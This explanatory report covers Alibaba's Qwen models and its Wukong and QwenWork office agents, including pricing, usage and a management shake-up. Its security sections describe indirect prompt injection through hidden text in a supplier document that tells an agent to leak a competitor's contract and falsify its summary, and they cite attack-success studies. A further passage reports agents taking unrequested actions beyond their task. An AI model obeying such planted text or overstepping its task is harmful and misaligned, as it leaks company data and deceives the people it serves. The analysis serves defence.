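Open models can therefore support cloud sales instead of competing with them. Developers try a small Qwen model for free, build their software around it and rent a larger one when they need it. Alibaba probably did close the weights of its best models for commercial reasons, but it gave up less openness than that change suggests.

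### Is Qwen3.6-Plus still available?

Alibaba Cloud still offered qwen3.6-plus in November 2026, but newer models had made it a poor choice for most new customers. The table gives Beijing prices per million tokens for the shortest requests. Some dates come from the names of dated model versions.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Input, yuan | Output, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | 2 | 12 |
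| Qwen3.6-Flash | 16 April | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20 May | 12 | 36 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 26 May | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 15 July | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 September | 12 | 36 |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | 10 | 30 |

Qwen3.7-Plus, the direct successor to Qwen3.6-Plus, costs the same for ordinary input and a third less for output. Requests above 256,000 tokens are also cheaper. According to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-plus*, the newer model can also read screens and operate apps, which makes it more suitable for office agents. A company might reasonably stay with Qwen3.6-Plus if it has already tested its agents on that model and does not want to repeat the testing.

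Qwen4-Max became generally available on 16 November after a five-day preview, as TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reported. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasted the closed weights with earlier Qwen flagships, although Alibaba had already kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed. Alibaba plans to release small and medium-sized Qwen4 models openly, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

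The 40-call job would cost 25.20 yuan on Qwen4-Max without caching, nearly five times as much as on Qwen3.6-Plus. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max uses fewer tokens and cuts the average cost of a task by 60% compared with the previous generation. For very long requests, Qwen3.6-Plus has lost much of its price advantage. Its input costs 8 yuan per million tokens, compared with 10 for Qwen4-Max, and its output costs 48 yuan, compared with 30.

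## Could a company safely let Wukong act?

Chen Hang's strongest argument for Wukong was control. At the March launch, he said other agents got AI to do work, while Wukong got it to work inside companies "safely, controllably and with a clear accounting of costs". According to KrASIA, this reflected nearly ten months of technical work by the DingTalk team.

A company that lets an agent send email and change files needs to know what data the agent can reach, what it did and how much it spent. If employees install a general-purpose agent on their own, the company may know none of this. Alibaba designed Wukong to address this problem. Its safeguards were useful against mistakes and snooping, but much weaker against an outsider who tricks the agent into doing harm using the employee's permissions.

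### The warning about OpenClaw

On 10 March 2026, a week before Wukong's launch, China's national cyber emergency response team, CNCERT, issued an alert about the open-source agent OpenClaw. CNCERT called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. Downloads were surging, and major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation. Because OpenClaw could read local files, call outside services and install extensions, an attacker who got in could easily take full control of the system, according to China Daily (2026).

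ForkLog lists the four dangers that CNCERT named:

- Hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent reveal the user's system keys.
- The agent could misunderstand a request and delete important data.
- Malicious plug-ins could steal keys or install other harmful software.
- OpenClaw itself contained security flaws, some of them serious.

Follow-up guidelines advised individuals to run OpenClaw only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, and not on their everyday work computers, according to China Daily's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. Chen Hang said DingTalk's customer service similarly advised companies not to use OpenClaw directly in the office unless trained professionals had secured it.

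Yet DingTalk's *Use the entrance* recommends running Wukong as a desktop program for "daily office work", with deep control of local files and applications. Wukong's default settings may well have been safer than OpenClaw's, but the first two dangers on CNCERT's list come largely from the language model, so they apply to any agent that reads outside material and can act on it.

### What each safeguard could prevent

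In its launch statement, Alibaba promised identity authentication, access controls and sandboxes. Identity checks stop a stranger from giving Wukong orders in an employee's name and let the company trace each action to a person.

Wukong inherited its permissions from the employee using it, so it could not open a payroll file that the employee could not open. An administrator also had to approve its access to the company's DingTalk data. According to DingTalk's *Privacy and security*, however, users could turn data access on but not yet off, and companies could not see which employees had installed Wukong. In mid-April, DingTalk added controls that let at least some companies decide who could use Wukong and with what permissions, according to its *Changelog*.

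A sandbox limits the damage from a bad command, because a faulty script that deletes every file it can reach destroys only the files inside the sandbox. KrASIA reported that Wukong's operations ran in a sandbox, but DingTalk advertised the desktop version as working mainly on the user's computer "without uploading to the cloud sandbox". The desktop version may still have had a local sandbox. But any sandbox has to let some changes through for the agent to edit the employee's real spreadsheet.

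Logs help a company find out afterwards what the agent did and which files it touched. Chen Hang pointed out that AI can read and write files thousands of times a second, so an agent could spoil a whole folder before anyone noticed. Saved file versions are a good answer to that because they let the company undo the changes. DingTalk's changelog lists version history for Wukong's documents as a new feature in the second half of April, about a month after the launch.

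If a task fails and the agent repeats it all night, a token budget stops the spending at a set credit limit. This limit became more important on 19 April, when DingTalk made Wukong retry failed tasks automatically.

### A supplier's document with hidden instructions

Suppose a purchasing employee who is allowed to read the company's contracts and send email asks Wukong to summarise a document from a new supplier. On the last page, in white text on a white background, the supplier has hidden instructions for AI agents to find a competitor's contract, email it to an outside address and leave this out of the summary.

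To summarise the document, the model has to process all of its text, including the white letters. The harness can label the text as outside material, and developers train models to prioritise the user's request. But the model receives both the request and the document as tokens, and nothing guarantees that it will treat only the request as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

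If the model follows the planted instructions, Wukong's safeguards do little to stop it. The employee's identity is genuine, and the employee is allowed to read the competitor's contract and send email. A sandbox that lets Wukong handle email will let this message through. The log records the email only after it has been sent. Rollback can restore a damaged file but can't remove a contract from someone else's inbox. The theft also uses too few tokens to reach any sensible token limit.

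DingTalk's FAQ says Wukong will not leak company data, because it works within the user's existing permissions. As the example shows, this doesn't follow, because an employee's permissions limit which contracts could leak but don't determine who receives them.

The security features of dws, DingTalk's command-line tool, have the same gap. DingTalk says in its guide that input checks prevent malicious instructions from tricking agents. These checks block disguised characters and file paths that lead outside the permitted folder, but they would not catch an ordinary sentence asking for a contract. The tool also sends login tokens only to approved web domains, which protects the employee's account but would not stop an email sent through DingTalk's own mail service.

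### How often agents follow planted instructions

No published test appears to cover Qwen3.6-Plus or Wukong, but researchers have tested several other Qwen models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to trick 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

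The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of these, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, the highest rate of any model, compared with 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. A company would not see a rate as high as 53% in ordinary use, because every attack in this set had already worked on at least one model, sometimes on Qwen3 VL itself. The attackers also knew more about the agent's task than a real supplier would.

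Qwen3.6-Plus is newer and normally reasons before it acts, while Qwen3 VL ran without reasoning. Reasoning may help a little, since 30% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 when it reasoned and 35% when it didn't.

*IterInject* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a closer relative of Qwen3.6-Plus, using an automated attacker that revised its planted instructions after each failure. The model followed the instructions in 162 of 248 cases, but only five of these attacks worked on the first attempt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows the same pattern in seven other agents. The original planted text worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, but attackers succeeded on 31% to 95% when allowed up to 64 attempts.

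A supplier can't see when Wukong fails inside a customer's office. But anyone could try Qwen3.6-Plus on Qwen Chat, so an attacker could practise on the same model, though not on Wukong's harness.

One result for a Qwen model looks better. In *INFUSE* (2026), the small Qwen3-4B followed planted instructions in 10.4% of runs, compared with an average of 19.6% across the models. But it completed only 65% of its tasks even when nobody attacked it, so it may have been too weak to carry out some of the attacks.

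In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw in the setting most like an office. They ran it on a real server with working email and chat accounts, and planted instructions in the material it would read. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Where the instructions were | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
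| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Tutorial on a web page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Link to outside code | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The supplier's file is most like the local documents, where the choice of model made the greatest difference. The choice made no difference in group chats, because OpenClaw gave other members' messages the same label as its owner's requests, and every model treated them as instructions. Wukong could also read DingTalk chats, and its safety there would have depended on how its harness labelled the messages.

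An attacker can do harm without getting the agent to send anything. The supplier's hidden text could instruct the agent to leave a penalty clause out of a summary. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted instructions in industrial documents, and they worked in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The rate was 62.8% for procurement and 59.0% for classifying goods for customs. Instructions to falsify the result worked most often, at 74% in procurement.

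### Approvals, narrower permissions and previews

The most direct way to protect against the contract theft is to require the employee's approval. Before emailing a new outside address, the harness would pause and show the employee the recipient and contents.

Zhao and colleagues tried a defence of this kind with GPT-5.3-Codex. One part looked for suspicious text before the model read it. The other checked every command and allowed it, blocked it or asked a person. Successful attacks fell from 46 to zero. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the agent issued 899 commands. The defence sent eight of them to a person and blocked one. That is about one request for approval every 15 tasks, which most employees would probably accept. But the researchers had written seven of the rules for the kinds of resources their attacks targeted, such as wallets and firewalls. New attacks might get through,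 and a company with more to protect would need more approvals.

Wukong asked for confirmation before some dangerous commands, but the feature had faults. DingTalk's changelog for 8 April includes a fix for an authorisation pop-up that failed to appear. On 13 April, DingTalk added a "full access mode" that gave the agent wider permissions for complex tasks. On 16 April, it fixed a fault in how the pop-up for dangerous commands was displayed, but did not say whether any commands had run without approval. Anyone who tried Qwen3.6-Plus in Wukong during its first two weeks was therefore using a product with unreliable approval steps.

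Narrower permissions would protect the contract even if nobody was paying attention. The agent needs to read only one document to write the summary, so it does not need access to the other contracts or the ability to send email. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent have only the permissions its current task requires and need explicit authorisation for more. Wukong instead began by inheriting all of the employee's permissions.

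A company could reduce some of the risk with dws, which can use only the DingTalk functions the company has granted to an application. The company could set up one application that reads documents and another that sends email. But most office jobs involve both, and someone has to decide which functions each job needs.

Skills make this harder because they can request more access than their task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed this problem in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or nearly 10%. Alibaba reviewed skills before listing them on Wukong's marketplace, which could have caught some with this problem.

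The dry-run option in dws could provide the preview for an approval step, but the harness has to require it and show the result to a person, because a model that has accepted the supplier's instructions can't be relied on to run a preview. DingTalk's guide also tells developers to add `--yes` when an agent uses dws, which skips the tool's own confirmation prompt. This is reasonable, since the prompt could leave an agent stuck, but the harness then has to do the checking.

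None of these measures would reliably catch the falsified summary, because the employee did ask for a summary. A harness could delete text that human readers can't see, which would remove the white letters but not a misleading sentence in ordinary print. For an important contract, someone still has to read the original.

### When the agent does more than it was asked

Agents also exceed their task when no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as an authorisation problem, in which an agent can finish the job and still do damage through extra steps the user never approved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the experiment, which ran four agent products on 500 harmless scenarios, about 7,500 runs in total. It reports that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took unrequested actions much less often than Claude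 Code and other products that allow the agent more freedom.

The wording of the request also affected how often Claude Code went too far. It never did when the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1% of runs without that sentence. Employees could add such a sentence to every request, but few would think to list everything an assistant should leave alone.

Inherited permissions let an overeager agent access far more than its task requires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads bank records to help plan a travel budget. Wukong might similarly have looked through an employee's private chats to find a good time for a meeting, since the employee's permissions would let it open them.

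More approval steps would slow people down, but users seem to complain more about agents that ask too little than about ones that ask too much. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5% of the failures users reported involved an agent going beyond its task, and 4.2% involved a serious or hard-to-reverse action taken without asking. Only 1.2% involved unnecessary questions.

### Audits and incidents

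There appears to be no independent security audit of Wukong and no public report of a security incident involving it. The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence of safety, because Wukong existed for less than five months, at first only for invited testers, and a successful attack may leave no sign in the agent's reply.

DingTalk said Wukong had more than 20 security and compliance qualifications, obtained through DingTalk, including ISO and SOC certifications. Such certificates are useful, but they mainly cover how a company manages security and protects data. They do not show how often an agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's text.

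Outsiders have tested similar products. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks on QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, succeeded. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports that planted instructions fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs against DeepSeek's agent harness, and that the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%.

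A rate of 5.6% is fairly good, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 40 planted documents would work is:

1 − 0.944⁴⁰ ≈ 0.90

In practice, attempts are not independent, because an agent that refuses one document will often refuse a similar one. But a company that receives thousands of outside documents should not rely on the model's refusals alone.

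A company could also have run its own tests on Wukong. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has useful examples, based on failures in earlier runs. In one, the user pastes in a customer's email containing planted instructions. In another, the user presses the agent to give someone unapproved administrator access.

### The QwenWork security centre

On 22 September 2026, seven weeks after QwenWork replaced Wukong, Alibaba announced a security centre for it. Chen Yusen, QwenWork's chief executive, said companies could not just add defences around the outside of a system. They had to plan for excessive permissions, data leaks and mistakes from the start. 财经网 described controls for each stage of a task:

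| Stage | Control | Effect on the supplier's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | A sandbox sets the limits within which the agent can work | Could keep the other contracts out of reach, if the company sets narrow limits |
| During the task | The company can require approval for high-risk actions or block them | Could stop the email, if the rules count it as high-risk |
| After a problem | Records show who started the task, what data the agent used and what it did, and a recovery function helps repair the damage | Helps the company investigate, but cannot recall the email |

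QwenWork can also grant agents the minimum permissions they need and detect sensitive information. These features address the main weakness of Wukong's inherited permissions, and the approval rules apply early enough to prevent harm. How well these protections work will depend on the default settings, because many small companies will never change them. Alibaba does not appear to have published results from attacks on the new system.

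Companies can also create "digital employees", agents with their own names, duties and permissions. A person is responsible for each one, and an administrator can switch it off. This gives companies much better control than they had over early versions of Wukong.

富立卡 (Fulika), a packaging company whose salespeople each handle more than 300 customer enquiries a day, uses three agents as "digital employees". One matches enquiries to products, one calculates prices, and one writes contracts and submits them for approval. Dividing the work this way can improve security, because the agent that reads messages from strangers doesn't need permission to issue contracts. But the agents share information about each sale. If text planted in an enquiry leads the first agent to record a discount nobody agreed to, the second may calculate the wrong price, and the contract could look normal to the approver.

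## Did Wukong work for its users, and why did Alibaba replace it?

Wukong could do useful work, but Alibaba employees reported errors in simple office jobs, and its desktop program got few visits. Alibaba replaced it after less than five months, probably because the company had three similar agents and Tencent was pulling ahead. A better model might have prevented some of Wukong's mistakes, but it would have done little to reduce the overlap between Alibaba's agents.

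### What Alibaba's own employees reported

In June 2026, Alibaba employees described Wukong's faults to the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (Zimubang). The most serious involved DingTalk documents. According to 字母榜's *谁来给阿里Agent扛旗？* (2026), Wukong sometimes confused adding text to a document with replacing the existing text. It also deleted images or left the word "loading" where content had been. When one employee asked it to post a group chat message mentioning a colleague, the @ and the name appeared as plain text, so the colleague got no alert.

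The causes in this table are inferences from how such software usually works, since Alibaba has not explained the faults.

| Reported fault | Likely cause | Could a better model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text instead of adding to it | The model misread the request or chose the wrong command | Yes, although a preview would be safer |
| Lost images | The harness turned the document into plain text for the model and wrote only the text back | Very little |
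| Wrote an @mention as plain text | A real mention normally needs the colleague's account number, which the command may not have accepted | Only if the command supported mentions |
| Returned a flow chart as formatted text instead of a picture | Wukong had no suitable drawing tool, or the model did not use it | In the second case |
| Opened many browser pages and explained failures poorly | Weak planning by the model and poor error messages from the harness | Partly |

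The employees were anonymous and did not say which version of Wukong they used or which model they had chosen, so their complaints cannot be attributed to Qwen3.6-Plus. They may have been harsher than ordinary customers because they could use Alibaba's rival agent QoderWork instead. One said they now rarely opened Wukong. 字母榜 warned that the comments did not represent all users.

Two other articles, which also rely partly on unnamed insiders, were similarly critical. Wu and Ma, in *Former DingTalk CEO Wuzhao’s desk has already been cleared out*, called the experience of using Wukong "so-so". Caijing magazine's *阿里将推出千问办公，旗下三款智能体合并* (2026) reported that Wukong had long been "half-finished".

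Reviewers outside Alibaba were more positive. In the watermelonwater.tech test, Wukong completed a Xiaohongshu search that Feishu's agent could not, and AI Programming Lab's reviewer was pleased with the web page and research report it produced. Most of these tasks involved creating something new, while the worst complaints concerned changes to existing documents. Mistakes there do more harm because overwriting a shared document destroys other people's work, whereas a user can discard a poor draft.

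Documents are also a large part of what people want from office agents. *这届AI办公，名字比产品还难用* (姚, 2026) reports that Anthropic studied about 1.2 million sessions with its agent, Claude Cowork. Business processes and operations made up 33.4% of the sessions, and writing and other content another 16.4%. Much of this work was collecting updates and preparing material for colleagues, so Wukong's faults affected some of the most common uses.

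There is little sign of measured results from Wukong's customers. The closest is Chen Hang's story about the shop that gained 100 customers, but he was promoting the product.

### The June visits

The research firm Analysys counted visits to 17 desktop office agents in China in June. 鞭牛士's *腾讯WorkBuddy单月访问量破2000万，领先中国PC端AI原生办公智能体* (2026) reported the highest counts, and Huxiu's *独家丨阿里两个秘密小组与悟空重组，目标并不是WorkBuddy* (2026) added Wukong's.

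| Product | Company | Desktop visits, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 20.97 million |
| TRAE IDE, Chinese version | ByteDance | 12.79 million |
| QoderWork | Alibaba | 7.88 million |
| Wukong | Alibaba | 1.31 million |

Wukong had about 2% of all visits, and QoderWork had six times as many. Because one person can make many visits, these figures don't show how many people used each product. If each user opened Wukong twice a day on 20 working days, about 33,000 users would account for all of its visits.

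The count probably missed people who used Wukong inside DingTalk, especially on their phones, because it covered separate desktop products. DingTalk had about 200 million monthly users in 2025, according to 伯虎财经's *腾讯打响“桌面”争夺战* (2026), published on DoNews. If 1% of them had used Wukong there once in June, that would have added two million uses, more than all the desktop visits.

But Wukong also trailed QoderWork inside Alibaba, where staff already worked in DingTalk. In June, Eddie Wu told the QoderWork team that its product ranked first among the group's AI tools in daily users, weekly users and tokens, 字母榜 reported. He was encouraging the team and apparently gave no numbers, but his ranking matches the desktop figures.

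Usage figures for Wukong's rivals also depend on what is counted. 东方财富网's *AI办公桌面端月活超3000万 WorkBuddy与百度搭子名列前二* (2026) gives WorkBuddy 11.15 million monthly desktop users in July, with Baidu's agent second at 6.74 million. Caijing magazine put WorkBuddy's daily users above 13 million in the same month. Daily users cannot outnumber monthly users, so the two sources must have counted different things. The higher figure may include phone users.

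### From Chen Hang's departure to QwenWork

On 4 June, a long resignation essay called "Inside DingTalk" spread from Alibaba's internal network to the public internet. According to Wu and Ma, its author had managed ONE, an AI feature that Chen Hang put at the centre of DingTalk in 2025. ONE once had about three million daily users. In early 2026, DingTalk moved the whole team to Wukong and took ONE offline. The author blamed leaders who kept changing direction and wanted one product to please both bosses and employees.

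Four days later, DingTalk's head of AI products, Ma Ruila, confirmed that he had resigned on 15 May. He described working seven days a week, starting at 9 a.m. and getting home at 2 a.m. DingTalk's staff had fallen from around 2,000 to just over 1,400 within little more than half a year of Chen Hang's return as its head.

Liao reported in *Alibaba Names 34-Year-Old Tech Geek as DingTalk’s New CEO* that on 10 June Alibaba's Partnership Committee, its top decision-making body, criticised DingTalk's management style as "not in line with Alibaba's culture". Chen Hang left the next day, and Chen Yusen replaced him. The Business Times' *Alibaba’s DingTalk chief departs after debate erupts over AI strategy* (2026) linked his departure to a dispute over products as well as management.

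Chen Yusen founded the security company Chaitin Tech at 22 and sold it to Alibaba in 2019. He and a team of about 50 then built MuleRun, an agent that runs long tasks on cloud computers. Alibaba was giving him one of its largest office products even though, in Wu and Ma's judgment, MuleRun had not yet found a firm market.

Chen Yusen soon combined the MuleRun and Wukong teams. On 2 July, Alibaba confirmed that it was merging both products with QoderWork, according to 智东西's *突发！阿里AI产线大整合，92年陈宇森统管三大Agent* (2026). The company promised existing users a smooth upgrade with no loss of benefits.

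The sources disagree about how much of each product survived, though none reported that Wukong was the base for QwenWork. 智东西 and Caijing magazine reported that QoderWork would be the base, while Huxiu reported that Alibaba built QwenWork anew from the technology of all three products. Engineers may have kept QoderWork's general design while rewriting much of the code.

Alibaba began the public test of QwenWork on 3 August, at first on the web and as a desktop program. It released Qwen3.8-Max, its new flagship model, the same day, though the version in Alibaba Cloud's price list dates from 2 September. Chen Yusen now ran one division containing both QwenWork and DingTalk.

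### Why Alibaba replaced Wukong

Wukong's poor quality explains why Alibaba did not build the new product on it. It explains the merger itself less well, because Alibaba could have finished Wukong instead. Wukong had been on the market for only three and a half months when Alibaba confirmed its plans.

Wukong's overlap with two other Alibaba products, QoderWork and MuleRun, is a better explanation. An Alibaba insider told Caijing magazine that the three had similar aims and split the company's limited computing power and engineers between them. The insider also said separate teams created all three after OpenClaw appeared in early 2026, but that cannot be quite right, because MuleRun dates from 2025. Huxiu's account fits the dates better. It reported that the three projects began in 2025 for different users and became more alike as customers asked for the same things. QoderWork came from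 a team that made tools for programmers, MuleRun from a team working on cloud agents, and Wukong from the rebuilding of DingTalk.

The management conflict probably explains Chen Hang's departure better than it explains the merger. According to Huxiu's sources, Alibaba's leaders were already discussing how to position the combined product in May and June. If so, at least some of the planning probably came before the essay became public. But the conflict may have made the merger easier. Wu and Ma thought Chen Hang would have struggled to accept a supporting role for DingTalk, and using QoderWork as the base put his own agent in a supporting role.

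Competition helps explain the timing. 姚 listed most of the launches below, which show how crowded the market had become.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Claude Cowork, research preview | Anthropic |
| 12 February | QoderWork, public test | Alibaba |
| 9 March | WorkBuddy | Tencent |
| 9 March | Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, announced | Microsoft |
| 17 March | Wukong, by invitation | Alibaba |
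| 3 June | Kimi Work, beta test | Moonshot AI |
| 9 June | TRAE Work, renamed from TRAE SOLO | ByteDance |
| 9 July | ChatGPT Work | OpenAI |
| 3 August | QwenWork, public test | Alibaba |

Tencent's WorkBuddy came out eight days before Wukong and grew much faster. According to 字母榜, Tencent reported that more than 60% of active users and more than 80% of paying users kept using it. In June, Tencent released a version for companies, which threatened DingTalk in its strongest market. Cao (2026) reported in *AI work agents* that Baidu and Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, were also seeking business customers by July.

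Tencent and ByteDance were also consolidating at about the same time. Tencent moved resources from its other agents to WorkBuddy, while ByteDance put its workplace app Feishu under Doubao, its main AI brand. Since neither company had DingTalk's management dispute, Alibaba might well have merged its agents even if Chen Hang had stayed.

A better model would have helped most with Wukong's quality, because the agent would have misread fewer requests. It could not have ended the management conflict or the duplicated work, and it might have worsened the shortage of computing power if it needed more to run. It also would not have given Alibaba a lasting advantage over Tencent, because by October the testers at DoNews could run a Qwen model inside Tencent's WorkBuddy.

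### Chen Yusen's case: written procedures first

The Qwen team wanted to rely on a stronger model, while Chen Hang wanted to rely on company data and software that agents could operate. According to 智东西, Chen Yusen argued while building MuleRun for putting written procedures first and using the model to support them. The publication expected him to bring the same idea to QwenWork.

A written procedure sets out who does what, in what order and under which rules. For a sales quote, it might require the seller to check the stock, apply the price list and ask a manager to approve any discount above 10%. An agent that follows this procedure does not have to work out the steps again for each customer. Chen Hang wanted the model to have more freedom. In his example of a large approval, the model would build a workflow to suit the request.

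Chen Yusen held this view because MuleRun and leading rival products produced similar results when his team gave them the same instructions. The results were similar because the products all used Anthropic's Claude, so MuleRun had to distinguish itself in another way. He wanted to make agents easier for people without technical skills to use.

Shu Junliang, QwenWork's head of product research, said in an interview published in *阿里整合 AI 办公力量后，千问办公怎么打这场大战？* (郑, 2026) that not every company process suits AI, because models invent facts and use up tokens. Ordinary software carries out fixed processes reliably, quickly and cheaply, while models are better at understanding everyday language and dealing with variety.

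If a company has written down every step and still needs an agent, it is usually because the information arrives in a messy form. A customer might send a photograph of an old box and ask for "the same again, but stronger". A model can work out which product the customer probably means, and ordinary software can then calculate the price.

The weakness of Chen Yusen's approach is that somebody has to write the procedures and keep them up to date. It is also less suited to informal work, such as chasing a late answer, where a stronger model can help more.

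### How Enterprise Context prepares company data

Procedures are of little use if the agent cannot find the right one. QwenWork launched Enterprise Context on 22 September to solve this problem. Descriptions by Shu and 财经网 suggest that it works roughly like this:

1. **Connect the sources.** The company links its chats, documents, meeting recordings and databases. These can come from DingTalk or from rivals such as Feishu and WeCom, Tencent's workplace app.
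2. **Extract the important information.** A built-in model shortens and organises the material. Alibaba says this uses very few tokens.
3. **Link related facts.** The system might connect a customer to its orders, contracts and meeting notes.
4. **Retrieve what the task needs.** The agent receives a small part of the information first and can follow the links to find more.
5. **Update the records.** New information changes what the agent retrieves next time.

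This is necessary even with a large context window. Shu pointed out that a single project can involve far more chats, documents, database records and drawings than a model can take in at once.

At Guming, a tea shop chain, nearly 10,000 front-line staff can use the system to learn new products and standards. This example supports Chen Yusen's point about data but weakens the DingTalk team's claim to special access, because Guming kept documents in Feishu, a rival's app.

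Shu also said that a company should own its organised data and be able to use it with any supplier's agent. If Alibaba keeps to this approach, customers could leave QwenWork more easily and choose agents on their merits.

The hardest part may be deciding which records are correct. Shu said companies are usually willing to share their data with an agent, but the records are numerous, varied and sometimes contradictory. If two price lists disagree, the system has to determine which one is current. Alibaba does not appear to have explained how the system does this, or to have published a test comparing agents with and without Enterprise Context. A mistake here could also spread further than an ordinary error, because every agent using the organised data would receive it.

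### Three agents for one packaging order

Fulika, the packaging company, shows how Chen Yusen's ideas could work together. Each salesperson handling 300 enquiries in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each one and also has to deal with six departments. Saving 20 seconds per enquiry would free up 100 minutes a day.

Fulika's three agents handle enquiries, quotes and contracts. Enterprise Context gives all three the same information about each sale, so the salesperson does not have to copy it between them.

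The order of work is fixed, which makes it easier to find out where a mistake began. But mistakes can still add up. If each agent were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the chance that a contract contained no mistake would be:

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

Out of 300 contracts, about 43 would contain an error. If ordinary software calculated the price correctly every time, only two steps would depend on a model:

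0.95² ≈ 0.90

Faulty contracts would then fall to about 29. Most enquiries never become contracts, so the real numbers would be much smaller, but the calculation shows why it helps to keep the model out of steps that follow exact rules.

财经网 gives no figures for the time Fulika saved or the mistakes its agents made. The article also reads like material from Alibaba, so the example is better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of how well it works.

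### What reviewers and customers found in QwenWork

Two reviews from the first days of the public test were mostly favourable. A reviewer for 爱范儿's *实测千问办公* (2026) used QwenWork with Qwen3.8-Max throughout. QwenWork turned Apple's quarterly results into a clear report, made an 11-page presentation for an imaginary lamp, and built a working game with rough graphics.

Before deleting a file, QwenWork explained in plain language what the command would do and asked for permission. When it proposed forcing a running program to close, it warned that unsaved data might be lost. But it identified the program only by its process number, 45499, and didn't explain why it had to close, so a user could hardly make an informed decision.

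光子星球's *千问办公实测* (2026) offers a better comparison with Wukong because the reviewer tested QwenWork with DingTalk. QwenWork summarised about 400 messages from a product team's group chat, listing decisions, disagreements and tasks. It then sent a colleague an urgent DingTalk reminder and booked a meeting after checking three people's calendars. Wukong had reportedly failed at a simple @mention, which suggests that the link with DingTalk had improved. But the review is enthusiastic, even mentioning free credits for new users, and the reviewer does not say whether anyone checked the summary against the messages.

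Neither review tests Chen Yusen's main claim, because Enterprise Context came out seven weeks later. Both also evaluate a new harness and a new model together, so they cannot show which caused the improvement.

QwenWork gives individual users less choice of model than Wukong did. Shu said companies can switch models, but most ordinary users should not have to deal with the differences between them. This would explain why DoNews's testers could not select Qwen3.8-Flash in QwenWork in October. It also makes it harder for outsiders to compare models within the same product.

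Some customers have reported results:

- **益海嘉里金龙鱼 (Yihai Kerry Arawana)**, a food company, used to need several days to work out the price of a new product. Staff looked up ingredients, stock and transport costs separately. They now submit a standard form, and an agent collects the data and does the calculation.
- **中控技术 (Supcon)**, an industrial automation company, used to need more than five days to turn a site survey into a proposal. It now takes as little as one day.

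Both examples come from 数智前线's *千问办公多端月活第一背后* (2026), which is very favourable to QwenWork. The food company's method fits Chen Yusen's position particularly well because a standard form specifies exactly what the agent needs to do. Supcon's figure is its best case, and neither company reported how often people had to correct the results.

A manager at Changan Automobile told Yicai Global that agents could make some tasks several times or even tens of times more efficient, but the company still wanted to analyse more systematically whether the gains exceeded the cost.

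Small online sellers use QwenWork too. 雷峰网's *付费用户占比超 20%，电商商家「涌入」千问办公* describes a merchant planning a shop for 3D-printed shoes. Before making any, he had AI research the market and prepare digital samples, pictures and product pages to see whether shoppers would click on them. His planned shop resembles the one-person businesses Alibaba had hoped to serve with Wukong.

### QwenWork by December 2026

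QwenWork passed 30 million users in its first month, and more than half were business users (叶, *千问办公上线首月用户数突破3000万，企业用户占比过半*, 2026). By October it led the market, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile (财闻, *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一*, 2026).

| Product | Monthly users, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| QwenWork | 46.7 million |
| WorkBuddy | 36.7 million |
| Doubao Work | 19.3 million |

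These figures include people who used QwenWork inside DingTalk. According to 数智前线, QuestMobile counted only those who interacted with it during the month, not those who merely had access. This method is sensible, but the figures can't be compared with June's desktop visits, so some of QwenWork's apparent growth since then comes from the change in what was measured.

QuestMobile may also have counted people twice if they used office agents on both a computer and a phone. Its total of 193 million users for all office agents is about the sum of 82.3 million computer users and just over 110 million phone users. Phone users were less active, using an office agent about ten times a month on average, compared with 21 times for computer users. If many of QwenWork's users reached it through DingTalk on their phones, its lead in actual work may be smaller than its lead in users.

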